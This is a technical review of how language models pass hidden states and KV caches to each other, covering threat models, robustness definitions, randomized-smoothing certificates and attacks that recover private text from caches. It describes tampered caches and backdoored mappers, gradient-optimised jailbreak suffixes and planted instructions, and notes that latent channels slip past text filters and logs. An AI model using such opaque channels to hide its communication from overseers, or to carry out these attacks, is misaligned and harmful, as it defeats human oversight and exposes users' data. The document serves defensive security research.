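# Securing the hidden-state messages that AI models pass to each other: attacks, defences and how to test them

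## What models send each other when they do not use text

Many applications of large language models divide a task among several models, or several copies of one model. For example, one plans, another criticises the plan and a third writes the answer. These models normally exchange text. The sender writes a message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the receiver reads it as it would any prompt. Since 2023, researchers have also built systems in which the sender instead passes on part of its internal numerical state, and the receiver continues from those numbers. Researchers call this latent communication. The state passed on is a latent message, and each transfer is a handoff. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys the work up to 15 July 2026 and compares eighteen methods.

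Passing hidden states instead of text is faster and, in some tests, more accurate, but nobody can read the messages. A filter that looks for suspicious words has no words to check, and a log of the exchange contains only vectors. How much this matters depends on what the sender passes on and where it enters the receiver, and the methods differ widely on both.

### How a second model can continue from the first one's state

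A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token position, called the position's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those probabilities.

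Layers combine information from different positions through attention. A layer computes three vectors from each position's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer compares that position's query q with the key kⱼ of each position up to and including it, then takes a weighted average of the values vⱼ. The weight on position j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each key vector.

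Since tokens cannot attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. The model therefore stores them at every layer in the KV cache. It first fills this cache by processing all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a step called prefill. It then generates one token at a time, and each new token attends to the cache and adds its own keys and values to it.

After prefill, the prompt affects the answer only through the cache, so a receiver that loads a sender's cache continues as if it had processed the text behind it. Between copies of the same model, this equivalence is exact. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the receiver's outputs match those it would give if it took the sender's outputs directly as input. Different models' caches are not directly compatible, so the transfer requires a mapper,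 a fitted function that converts one model's cache into a form the other can use.

The receiver may process almost none of the prompt itself. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) set up their transfers so that the receiver processed only the last token of the prompt, which is part of the header that opens its answer. Everything before that token came from the sender. They compared each transfer with a native run, in which the receiver processes the same text itself. A native run is the natural baseline for any claim about a latent channel.

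### One vector per position: embeddings and hidden states

A single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. Liu compares this with roughly 40,000 bits for one hidden state. The larger figure measures storage, not how much information a receiver has been shown to use, and a text message can spread its content over many tokens. Sampling a token still discards some information, which the earliest of these methods tried to preserve.

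*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CIPHER, a system for debates in which models revise their answers after seeing each other's. CIPHER sends an average of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary, each weighted by the probability pᵢ that the model gives that token: Σ pᵢ·embᵢ. Ordinary generation would pick a single token instead. If the model gives substantial probability to both "9" and "6", the vector contains a share of both. The receiver takes these vectors as input in place of token embeddings. Neither model needs extra training, but the two must share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. Across five reasoning data sets, CIPHER beat debate in text by 0.5 to 5.0%. The low end of that range means little, because the larger data sets were tested on 200 questions, and 0.5% of 200 is one question.

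Hidden states carry more of the sender's computation but are harder for the receiver to use. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Interlat. The sender generates a plan as usual, and Interlat keeps the last-layer hidden state behind each token, so a plan of 100 tokens gives 100 vectors. A small trained adapter rescales these vectors before they, too, enter at the receiver's input, between two special marker tokens.

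The receiver also needs fine-tuning. Part of the training objective rewards it for answering differently when given the right message than when given a message from another task. Another part keeps its output close to what the written plan would have produced. The receiver did not distinguish between right and wrong messages for roughly the first 2,200 training steps, then learned to do so quite suddenly.

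On Alfworld, a text simulation of household chores, a receiver built on Qwen2.5-7B completed 70.5% of the familiar kinds of task with latent messages and 64.3% when given the written plan instead. Du and colleagues' baseline, a model fine-tuned on full written plans, completed 67.1%. On the MATH benchmark, Interlat scored 36.9%, below the baseline's 38.4%, and did better only on the hardest problems. Du and colleagues also trained a separate sender to compress its messages to as few as eight vectors, which cut communication time by a factor of up to 24. They call the work a feasibility study, which seems right.

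### The whole cache, between copies of one model

In LatentMAS, a system by Zou and colleagues, each model first runs for up to 80 steps without writing text. At each step, it multiplies its last-layer hidden state by a matrix that moves it back into the range of ordinary input embeddings, then uses the result as its next input. The system then copies the keys and values from all layers, for both the prompt and these steps, and places them in front of the next model's own cache, layer by layer. Only the last model in the chain writes text. The method needs no training because a formula gives the matrix from the model's existing weights, but all the participants have to be the same model.

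This makes the messages large. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache of Qwen3 8B at 144 KiB per token position, about 18 times the size of a single continuous vector for the same position. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026) reports that LatentMAS messages on the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged between 144 and 296 MiB per problem, even though the problems were fairly short.

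The message also grows along the chain, because each model appends its own cache to the one it received. The last model therefore holds states from every earlier model, including those for its instructions, which matters when drawing a trust boundary. Rossi and colleagues split 120,000 tokens of Wikipedia among three models and found that on every task the combined caches left the receiver too little room in its context window to generate an answer. However, Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, kept only 9.9 to 20.2% of the prompt portion of the cache and stayed close to full accuracy.

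Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with text on nine benchmarks in two arrangements: a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, and a hierarchy in which specialists report to a summariser. They report that in the chain, LatentMAS raised average accuracy by 2.8% over text, ran 4 times faster and produced 70.8% fewer output tokens. In the hierarchy, it raised average accuracy by 4.6%, ran 4.3 times faster and produced 83.7% fewer output tokens.

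The evidence for the speedup is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy, so a designer who adopts this channel can expect to save time but can't count on better answers. In the 24 published per-task comparisons with text for the chain on Qwen3 models, the unweighted average gain was about 1.5 percentage points, and nearly half of it came from two coding benchmarks. Text did better in four of the 24. Liao and colleagues later extended the method to Qwen3.5, a hybrid design in which some layers keep a running summary (a recurrent state) instead of a growing cache, so the sender has to pass on both. The speedups over text were smaller, from 1.16 to 2.78 times. On the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions, accuracy ranged from four points below text to ten points above, with 100 problems per benchmark.

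### Caches converted between different models

Conversion between different models comes in two forms, and the difference matters for security because it decides whether the receiver still reads the text.

In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), both models prefill the same input. A network called a fuser uses their two caches to compute a correction, which is added to the receiver's cache. A learned switch at each layer controls whether the correction is applied. Only the fuser is trained, on 500,000 examples of general instruction data. Fu and colleagues report accuracy 3.1 to 5.4% above text exchange and an average speedup of 2.5 times. For one small pair of models, text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender to write its message, while Cache-to-Cache took 445 in total. *Latent Cache Flow* points out that because the fuser translates token by token,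 both models need identical context, which agents with different jobs rarely have. It replaces a 956 MB fuser with a 13 MB adapter that sends a summary of what the receiver lacks.

The other form removes the receiver's prefill altogether. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) presents a linear mapper for services that switch between a small and a large model of the same family in the middle of a conversation. For each layer of the receiver, the mapper selects the sender layers that best predict that layer's cache. It removes from the keys the rotation that encodes token position, applies a separate linear map for each attention head, and then applies the receiver's own rotation.

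Heo and colleagues fit the maps without gradient training. They run 500 text sequences of 1,024 tokens through both models, collect the sender's keys or values in a matrix X and the receiver's in Y, and solve W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty λ that keeps the solution stable. Fitting takes 47 to 87 minutes per model pair on one eight-GPU server, and the mapper occupies 4 to 12 GB.

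The main reported result is that the receiver keeps 73 to 98% of its native accuracy in four of the six pairs tested. The averages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because four of the five tests are multiple choice, where a model that has lost the content entirely can still score by guessing. The fifth, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems that need several steps of reasoning and an answer the model must write itself.

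| Sender → receiver | Accuracy kept, average of five tests | Same, counting chance as zero | Accuracy kept on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B → 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3 8B → 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3 3B → 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

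Only the first pair keeps nearly all of its score. The Llama pair is in the successful group but loses four fifths of its score on mathematics. These percentages measure how much of the large model's accuracy the pair keeps, so they don't show whether the small model would have done as well by answering on its own.

Mapping the cache saves time when the sender has already read the text. For the first pair, at 32,000 tokens, mapping took 278 milliseconds and a fresh prefill took 6,975 milliseconds. Heo and colleagues report speedups of 2.7 to 25 times across all their measurements.

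They also found almost no relationship across model pairs between how closely a mapper reproduced the receiver's native keys on calibration text and how much accuracy survived (a correlation of −0.20). Accuracy depended on whether the errors fell in directions that the receiver's attention reads. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network raised the worst pair from 58.7 to 95.5% on HellaSwag, one of the multiple-choice tests, by moving errors out of those directions. *CacheLink* (2026) reports a related effect on the Qwen3 14B-to-32B pair, where the converted cache became less useful over long inputs even as its numerical error fell. Numerical closeness is therefore poor evidence that the receiver will behave as it would with its own cache, for an honest mapper and presumably all the more for a tampered one.

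Later work refines this linear mapping. *CacheBridge* (2026) starts from the same ridge fit to build a more compact mapper. CacheLink adds nonlinear corrections and trains them on the receiver's actual continuations, and *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) extends the approach to hybrid models. Heo and colleagues left transfer between model families as an open problem. Baser and colleagues describe SwaT, a trained mapper that transfers between families by matching the two models' tokens through their character positions in the text.

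### How much of this is in use

Machines that run the same model routinely pass caches to each other. Baser and colleagues note that production serving systems already move caches across servers, requests and storage tiers, for instance when one group of machines handles prefill and another handles generation. Liu classes this as reuse of computation, separate from messages between agents. That distinction helps in comparing research papers but is less useful for security, because the same kind of data enters the receiver at the same place in both cases. The cases differ in who computed the data and from which text.

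Hidden-state messages between agents and caches converted between models are still used almost only in research. Baser and colleagues cite a first hosted service for converted prefill, announced in November 2026. The experiments described here all used open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, partly because these methods need access to the internals of both models, which the makers of closed models do not give to outsiders.

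Baser and colleagues describe a possible future deployment in which a coding assistant delegates reading a web page to a cheaper model, receives that model's cache through a mapper, and writes its patch without computing its own representation of the page.

### Two meanings of "decoding"

"Decoding" a latent message can mean two things. In engineering, it means that the receiver generates output from the cache after prefill, and so acts on the message. It can also mean that an inspector turns the message into text that a person can read. A security review needs to know which meaning is intended in any claim that a latent message can be decoded. "Readout" is a safer word for the inspector's work.

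Some systems include a readout, which converts hidden-state messages into text. Pham and colleagues convert each CIPHER vector into the token whose embedding is nearest, and LatentMAS has a debug mode that renders a model's unwritten reasoning as text. But the receiver acts on the vectors, and the text comes from a separate computation that can disagree with them. In CIPHER, for example, rounding to the nearest token drops the weight on all the other tokens, which is the information the method is designed to transmit. Attackers can use readouts too, since someone who obtains a cache can often recover the prompt that produced it. Liu recommends keeping text for final answers and anything else that people must oversee, and using latent messages only for intermediate traffic between closely coupled models.

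## Naming the attacker and defining robustness

Judging whether a latent channel is secure requires a written threat model that specifies where the attacker is, what they can read or change, and which property of the system must hold despite the attack. A defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another. For example, a cryptographic signature lets the receiver detect that a message was altered in transit, but an attacker who has taken over the sending machine can attach a valid signature to a harmful message.

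Three papers from 2026 attack latent channels directly, and each defines its threat model differently. Baser and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the handoff that the attacker exploits. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) rank attackers by their access to a system in which several specialists, each holding part of the evidence, pass KV caches to a coordinator that writes the answer. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacks LatentMAS, Zou and colleagues' chain of identical models, and specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Together, the papers cover six attacker positions.

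### Where the attacker can sit

An observer reads messages in transit and changes nothing. In Baser and colleagues' tests, the observer knows only the receiving model, which is public. An on-path attacker can change a message after an honest sender has produced it, swap it for one from another session, replay an old one or drop it. Someone with access to stored caches can do much the same without intercepting messages. Because serving systems keep caches for reuse, one altered entry could affect many later requests.

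A sender is compromised when the attacker controls the sending model or the machine that runs it. Baser and colleagues describe two ordinary ways this could happen. An operator may download a tampered model from a public hub such as Hugging Face, or the prefill may run on someone else's server. Swapping in a tampered model causes no compatibility error, because the mapper accepts a cache from any model with the right architecture.

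The mapper's supplier is a separate risk. A malicious supplier can provide the finished mapper, or the calibration data or precomputed statistics that the operator uses to fit it. Commercial services already fit mappers on customers' data and let customers download the weights.

An outside attacker writes a web page, email or document that the sender will read. They have no access to the system and needn't know that it uses latent messages. A user who submits a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, also acts only through text. In some systems, the user can also trigger handoffs by switching models mid-conversation.

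Altering a cache directly takes far more access than writing a web page. Wang and colleagues list where an attacker might get that access: compromised inference servers, software that stores or moves caches, debugging tools that expose intermediate states, and third-party components that carry out the handoff. A reviewer can use the list to record who has such access in a given deployment.

### Three levels of access

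Brito and Baquero define three levels of attacker. The weakest controls only the sender's visible text. The second can also overwrite the sender's cache. The strongest can also compute gradients through the coordinator. A gradient shows how each small change to the input would change the output, so the attacker can search for a damaging change instead of guessing. Attacks like this, which use knowledge of the model's weights, are called white-box attacks.

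Gradients can also help an attacker who cannot write tensors. In one of Baser and colleagues' attacks, the attacker knows the weights of the sender, mapper and receiver but submits only text. The attacker uses gradients through the whole path to choose 20 tokens to add after a harmful request. It therefore makes sense to record what an attacker can write separately from what the attacker knows.

White-box knowledge is a sensible default assumption because systems that use latent messages are likely to run open-weight models, which attackers can download too. A privately fine-tuned receiver or a secret mapper makes the attack harder, but only while the weights stay private.

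Five properties can be at stake:

- Confidentiality means that nobody else learns what the message contains.
- Integrity means that the message arrives as the sender produced it.
- Origin means that it comes from the claimed sender and belongs to the current session. An old message replayed without changes keeps its integrity but fails this test.
- Safe behaviour means that the receiver still refuses harmful requests, ignores planted instructions and resists being steered to a wrong answer.
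- Availability means that the receiver can still do useful work.

| Position | Text only | Write access to tensors | Gradients as well | Main properties at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads messages, changes nothing | – | Can use the weights to improve reconstruction of the text | Confidentiality |
| On-path attacker | – | Alters, swaps, replays or drops an honest message | Searches for the most damaging change | All five |
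| Someone with access to stored caches | – | Reads or overwrites caches awaiting reuse | Searches for the most damaging change | All five |
| Compromised sender | Lies in its visible text | Sends any cache it likes, correctly signed | Optimises the cache against the receiver | Safe behaviour, availability, confidentiality of what it reads |
| Supplier of the mapper | Contributes calibration text | Supplies altered weights that affect every converted message | Trains the mapper to misbehave on a trigger | Safe behaviour, availability |
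| Outsider who writes content | Plants an instruction | – | Optimises the wording through the whole path | Safe behaviour |

The experiments cover this table unevenly. Baser and colleagues restrict their compromised sender to running public models with the refusals removed. They call this the weakest form of such control and treat their results as a lower bound, since a real attacker could write arbitrary tensors. Brito and Baquero keep the planner and coordinator honest and, in their main tests, compromise one specialist at a time. Wang and colleagues protect the final model in the chain. None of the three threat models covers a system where most senders are hostile or where the attacker controls the coordinator.

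The papers also count success differently, so their main results are not comparable. Wang and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy and require the outputs to remain valid for the task, so gibberish does not count as a successful attack. They leave out jailbreaks, data leaks and misuse of tools. Brito and Baquero score answers against a key and, when the attacker pushes a particular wrong answer, record how often the coordinator chooses it. Baser and colleagues report the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the receiver does what the attacker wants) and subtract the rate in the native run.

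### A definition of robust decoding

Let x be the text behind a handoff and m the message that an honest sender produces from it. Let A(m) be the set of all messages that a particular attacker can turn m into, including m itself. Write N(x) for the receiver's behaviour in its native run and R(m′) for its behaviour when it continues from a message m′. Choose a distance d between behaviours and a tolerance ε. The receiver decodes robustly at x, against that attacker, if the following holds:

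For every m′ in A(m), the receiver rejects m′, or d(R(m′), N(x)) ≤ ε.

This definition combines criteria that the papers use separately, and it is not standard. The native baseline comes from Baser and colleagues, and the option to reject comes from Brito and Baquero, whose coordinator fails closed, meaning that it discards a message that fails a check. When the attacker supplies text, the text itself changes to some x′, and the comparison is with N(x′). Baser and colleagues make this comparison by giving the receiver the same jailbreak or planted instruction to read directly, which isolates the effect of the handoff.

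Under this definition, the defence a receiver needs depends on the attacker. An on-path attacker can replace m with any tensor of the right shape, and no receiver can respond acceptably to all of them, so safety depends on rejection. A receiver that can authenticate messages rejects everything except what the honest sender produced. Authentication doesn't help against a compromised sender, because its harmful messages pass the check. The receiver must either reject those messages on other grounds or behave acceptably when it uses them.

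A receiver that rejects every message satisfies the definition of robustness but is useless, so a claim of robustness also needs to include the share of honest messages that the receiver accepts.

The standard is also relative to how the receiver behaves when it reads the text itself, so a perfectly robust channel would preserve the receiver's existing failures. When the receivers in Baser and colleagues' main tests read the text themselves, they complied with 18.8% (Qwen3 32B), 25.0% (Ministral 3 14B) and 30.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) of harmful requests from HarmBench.

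Some systems have no native run to compare with. In LatentMAS, a message includes reasoning steps that the sender never wrote down, so the receiver has no equivalent text to read. Wang and colleagues, like Brito and Baquero, use the same latent system without an attack as their baseline. This is the best substitute available, but it hides any harm the handoff itself causes, because that harm is present in both runs.

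The choice of distance matters because requiring identical text would be too strict. Baser and colleagues found that changing only the batch size, the number of requests processed together, altered 47% of native answers on HarmBench and 64% of answers after a handoff, because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. The verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed in only 2.1% and 2.9% of cases, respectively, and independent runs differed by up to 2 percentage points. A system would therefore fail a test with zero tolerance even if nobody had attacked it.

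Comparing verdicts avoids most of this noise but ignores everything the verdict leaves out. A finer option is to compare the probabilities that the receiver gives to each next token. Baser and colleagues train a defence to minimise a distance of this kind:

d = Σ KL(P_native(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P_message(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁)), summed over t = 1 to 32.

Here y is the reply from the native run, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This distance detects shifts that do not yet change the answer, but it covers only the first 32 tokens, so a reply that goes wrong later can still score well.

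### Why the definition from image classifiers fits badly

Most research on adversarial robustness began with image classifiers and uses a simpler definition. A classifier g is robust at an image x, within radius r, if g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ whose norm is at most r. The norm is usually the Euclidean length (ℓ2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. This is called norm-ball robustness because the permitted altered images fill a ball around x. The definition suits images because a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person, so the correct label should stay the same.

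Latent messages lack that link. Nobody can look at two caches and judge that they mean the same thing, and an attacker with write access has no reason to keep the change small. Distance is also a poor guide to harm. Brito and Baquero found that reversing the sign of part of a message did no measurable damage, while an optimised change that kept the honest message's magnitude was highly damaging. Reversing a vector moves it as far as possible without changing its length, so the harmless change was roughly as large as a length-preserving change can be.

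Norm balls remain useful for comparing defences under a fixed attack budget. Baser and colleagues, for example, perturb the sender's input embeddings by up to a tenth of each embedding's norm. They report that larger radii broke every pipeline, including those with their defence. Robustness inside such a ball is little evidence of robustness against a compromised sender, who can make changes larger than the radius allows.

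### Certified robustness by randomized smoothing

Even when changes are limited to a norm ball, failed attacks don't prove robustness. Many defences for image classifiers looked sound until someone tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. A certificate proves that no change within the ball's radius can alter the output. Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get a certificate for a large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the exact size of the guarantee.

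The method starts from any classifier f and adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to the input. It repeats this many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. Let pA be the probability of that class under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every change with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

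Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.

With two classes, the proof is short. A change δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by δ. The only known fact about f is that it assigns a share pA of the original cloud to class A. In the worst case, f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, and the cloud moves straight towards it. Class A's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). The general formula gives the same radius when pB = 1 − pA.

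The proof assumes nothing about f, which makes the method attractive for language models. The bound is also tight, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same pA and pB would give a different answer. On the ImageNet photograph collection, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

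### A worked example for one hidden state

Hidden states in Qwen3-4B, the model Brito and Baquero use for most of their attacks, have 2,560 numbers. For round figures, this example assumes a hidden state of that size with a norm of 100, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate. Smoothing needs a fixed set of classes, so the output here is a verdict, "refuses" or "complies". If 90% of noisy runs give the same verdict, then pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1.

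The noise vector has a norm of about 0.2 × √2,560 ≈ 10.1, roughly a tenth of the state's norm of 100. The certified radius is (0.2/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.26, so the guarantee covers only deliberate changes of up to about a quarter of one per cent of the state's norm. Reversing the state's sign would move it by 200, far outside that radius.

More consistent verdicts help only a little, because the operator has to estimate pA from samples and use a lower bound. If all of 100,000 noisy runs agreed, that bound would be about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius would rise to 0.76. Certifying a radius of 10 with pA still at 0.9 would require σ ≈ 7.8. Noise at that level would have a norm of about 395, nearly four times that of the state, and would probably change the verdict.

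The gap is larger for a whole cache. Rossi and colleagues give a figure of 144 KiB per token for Qwen3 8B, so a 1,000-token cache would hold about 74 million numbers at two bytes each. Noise of 0.2 per coordinate would have a norm of about 1,700, while the formula would still give a radius of 0.26 for the same probabilities. Cohen and colleagues answer a similar objection about large images by showing that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise before its content disappears, so σ can grow with the number of pixels. Long caches may have similar redundancy, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

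A radius this small could cover rounding errors or light compression, but it probably would not constrain an attacker. To confirm that a received message lies within 0.26 of the honest one, the receiver would normally need the honest message, and could use that instead.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the original ImageNet procedure took up to 100,000 samples per image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or roughly 108 seconds of GPU time each. For a latent message, each sample would be another run of the receiver, which would wipe out the time saved by not using text. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the sampling, though it too works with images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) adds that useful certificates usually require a model trained on noisy inputs, which lowers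 its accuracy on clean ones. An operator therefore can't expect useful certificates from adding smoothing to an off-the-shelf receiver.

Noise shaped to the data might do better than noise that is equal in every direction. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests this on language models that classify network traffic. With Llama 3 8B on one data set, at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.05, equal noise certified 4% of cases and shaped noise 76%. On a second data set, with a Qwen3 model, equal noise certified 98% and shaped noise 100%. On a third, again with Llama 3, equal noise certified 5% and shaped noise 4%. The idea seems worth trying on caches, since some directions affect the receiver's attention far more than others, but these results are for traffic features and do not show that it would work on caches.

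### Certificates for language models in 2025 and 2026

Many recent certificates for language models count edits to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies a safe or harmful verdict against a number of changed tokens, and abstains when its samples don't separate the two. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths over word substitutions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) counts changed characters in a jailbreak's suffix and gives a probabilistic guarantee that allows a small share of the altered suffixes to keep working.

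Such certificates cover attacks by an outsider who writes content, but not by someone who writes tensors, because a tensor need not correspond to any text. They also apply to a model that reads the text itself, so they do not automatically hold for a receiver that continues from another model's cache.

The number of edits also doesn't reliably reflect how much the meaning changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if removing two tokens makes a harmful request harmless, the correct verdict changes after two edits. No sensible certificate for that request can therefore have a radius greater than one.

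*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tries to relate distance to meaning. The operator lists edits that preserve a given text's meaning, such as synonyms, and edits that change it, such as a negation or a different quantity. The method computes the embedding of each edited text and compares the largest squared distance in the first group with the smallest in the second. If the smallest distance in the second group is larger, the embedding separates the two groups around that text. The certificate covers only the listed edits, but the same comparison would be a useful test of any distance proposed for latent messages.

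Work on internal vectors is more relevant to this problem but offers weaker guarantees. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to token embeddings and combines the results as the model generates its answer. This reduced jailbreaks in experiments that the paper describes as an initial proof of concept. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) does extend certificates to models that generate text, but only for changes to an input image.

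*Beyond Confidence* (2026) measures how far the final hidden state h can move before the next-token probabilities, softmax(Wh), change too much, where W is the matrix that turns the state into token scores. This margin applies to one prediction at the last layer. A KV cache enters at every layer and affects every token of the answer, so the margin covers only a small part of the risk.

*GeoLAN* (2026) follows changes through all the layers. It divides the space of hidden states into regions and proves a bound on how much the output changes if every token's state stays in the same region at every layer. The proof doesn't give values for the constants in the bound, so an operator can't calculate a radius from it. An attacker who can write tensors can move a state into another region, where the bound no longer applies. None of these works certifies a KV cache passed from one model to another.

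## What an observer can recover from a latent message

The text and the model's weights determine every number in a KV cache, so anyone with the same weights can run candidate texts through the model until the numbers match. Nobody can read the cache by eye, but it isn't encrypted, because a transformer has no secret key. With encrypted data, someone without the key can learn almost nothing about the message except its length.

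The first layer is the easiest place to look for a match, because no position has attended to any other yet. Let E[t] be the embedding of token t, and let N be the normalisation that rescales it. Wₖ and Wᵥ are the matrices that produce keys and values, and Rₚ is the rotation that encodes position p. Leaving out the constant vectors that some models add, a token t at position p has

k = Rₚ Wₖ N(E[t]) and v = Wᵥ N(E[t]).

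In the first layer, the value depends only on the token. The key also depends on the position, but anyone who knows the position can undo the rotation. An observer can therefore build a table of the first-layer key and value of every token in the vocabulary once, then look up each position of an intercepted cache in it.

### What a converted cache gives away

A mapper introduces errors into every key and value, which might make this lookup less accurate. Baser and colleagues tested this on 500 synthetic private records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes. Each record had ten fields, including names, social security numbers and diagnoses, and a field counted as recovered only if it was exactly right. The observer knew only the receiving model, which was public.

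The lookup recovered 94.6% of tokens and all ten fields of all 500 records through the default Qwen mapper, a ridge regression of the kind Heo and colleagues introduced. If errors were independent, a ten-token string would be recovered intact with probability 0.946¹⁰, or about 57%. Since all 5,000 fields were recovered, the errors must have been elsewhere in the records, so the average token rate understates the leak.

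The Llama mappers reproduced the first layer less faithfully. The lookup recovered 79.4 to 94.1% of tokens, including names and diagnoses, but missed most strings of digits. If errors were independent, a ten-token string would be recovered intact about 10% of the time at the bottom of that range. An operator measuring a channel's leakage should therefore count whole secrets as well as tokens. Every Qwen and Ministral mapper leaked at least 94.5% of tokens, and SwaT, the trained mapper that works across model families, leaked as much as the fitted ones.

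Baser and colleagues argue that any useful mapper will leak in this way, because it must reproduce the receiver's first-layer states, which encode the tokens. Keeping the sending model private therefore gives little protection once its cache has passed through a mapper, because the mapper converts the content into the form of a public model, where the observer's table applies.

### Recovery from deeper layers

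A designer who sends only the deeper layers, where each vector combines information from many positions, may still expose most of the tokens. Baser and colleagues used public text to train probes, which are simple predictors that read a property from a hidden vector. The probes recovered 51 to 86% of tokens from deeper layers of converted Qwen caches.

A search can do better on caches that have not been through a mapper. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a collision attack, in which the observer reconstructs the text from left to right. At each position, the observer appends candidate tokens to the text recovered so far, runs them through a local copy of the model, and picks the token whose key or value is unusually close to the intercepted one. This works because the state at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Trying the most probable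 tokens first makes the search fast. On Llama 3.2 1B, limiting the search to the most probable eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time per layer from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds and kept 96.1% of the accuracy.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack, which needs the cache of any single layer, on 1,000 conversations from a public collection. They used BERTScore to measure how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original, with identical texts scoring 1. With a general-purpose threshold for a match, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.87 at the first layer, 0.65 at a middle layer and 0.76 at the last. When the attacker could tune the threshold on known inputs, the score was 1.00 at all three.

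A purely algebraic attack inverts the matrices that produce the keys and values. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored only 0.07 even at the first layer, because the model's keys and values have fewer dimensions than its hidden states, which leaves the matrices without a unique inverse. The search attack recovered the text from the same first-layer cache, so a failed inversion is weak evidence that a cache is safe.

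Long inputs don't seem to offer much protection either. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of model serving, cites a result in which attackers recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3. The token-matching score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.88 out of 100.

### Why different texts leave different states

There is also a mathematical reason to expect recovery to work. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token. "Injective" means that no two inputs share an output. The proof covers standard text-generating transformers that have smooth components, start from random weights and are trained for a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

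In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the prompts different final states. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of choosing weights that make the distance zero, and they show that training does not move the weights to such values.

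The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Two prompts can collide, meaning they produce the same hidden state, if the model uses coarse rounding or non-smooth components, or if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. Because deployed models store numbers with limited precision, these experiments are more relevant to an operator than the proof.

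*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that injectivity guarantees only one prompt fits a state, but that prompt can still be hard to compute efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' own recovery algorithm, SIPIT, searches from left to right in time proportional to the length of the text, and it needs the states at every position of a layer. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone as an open problem.

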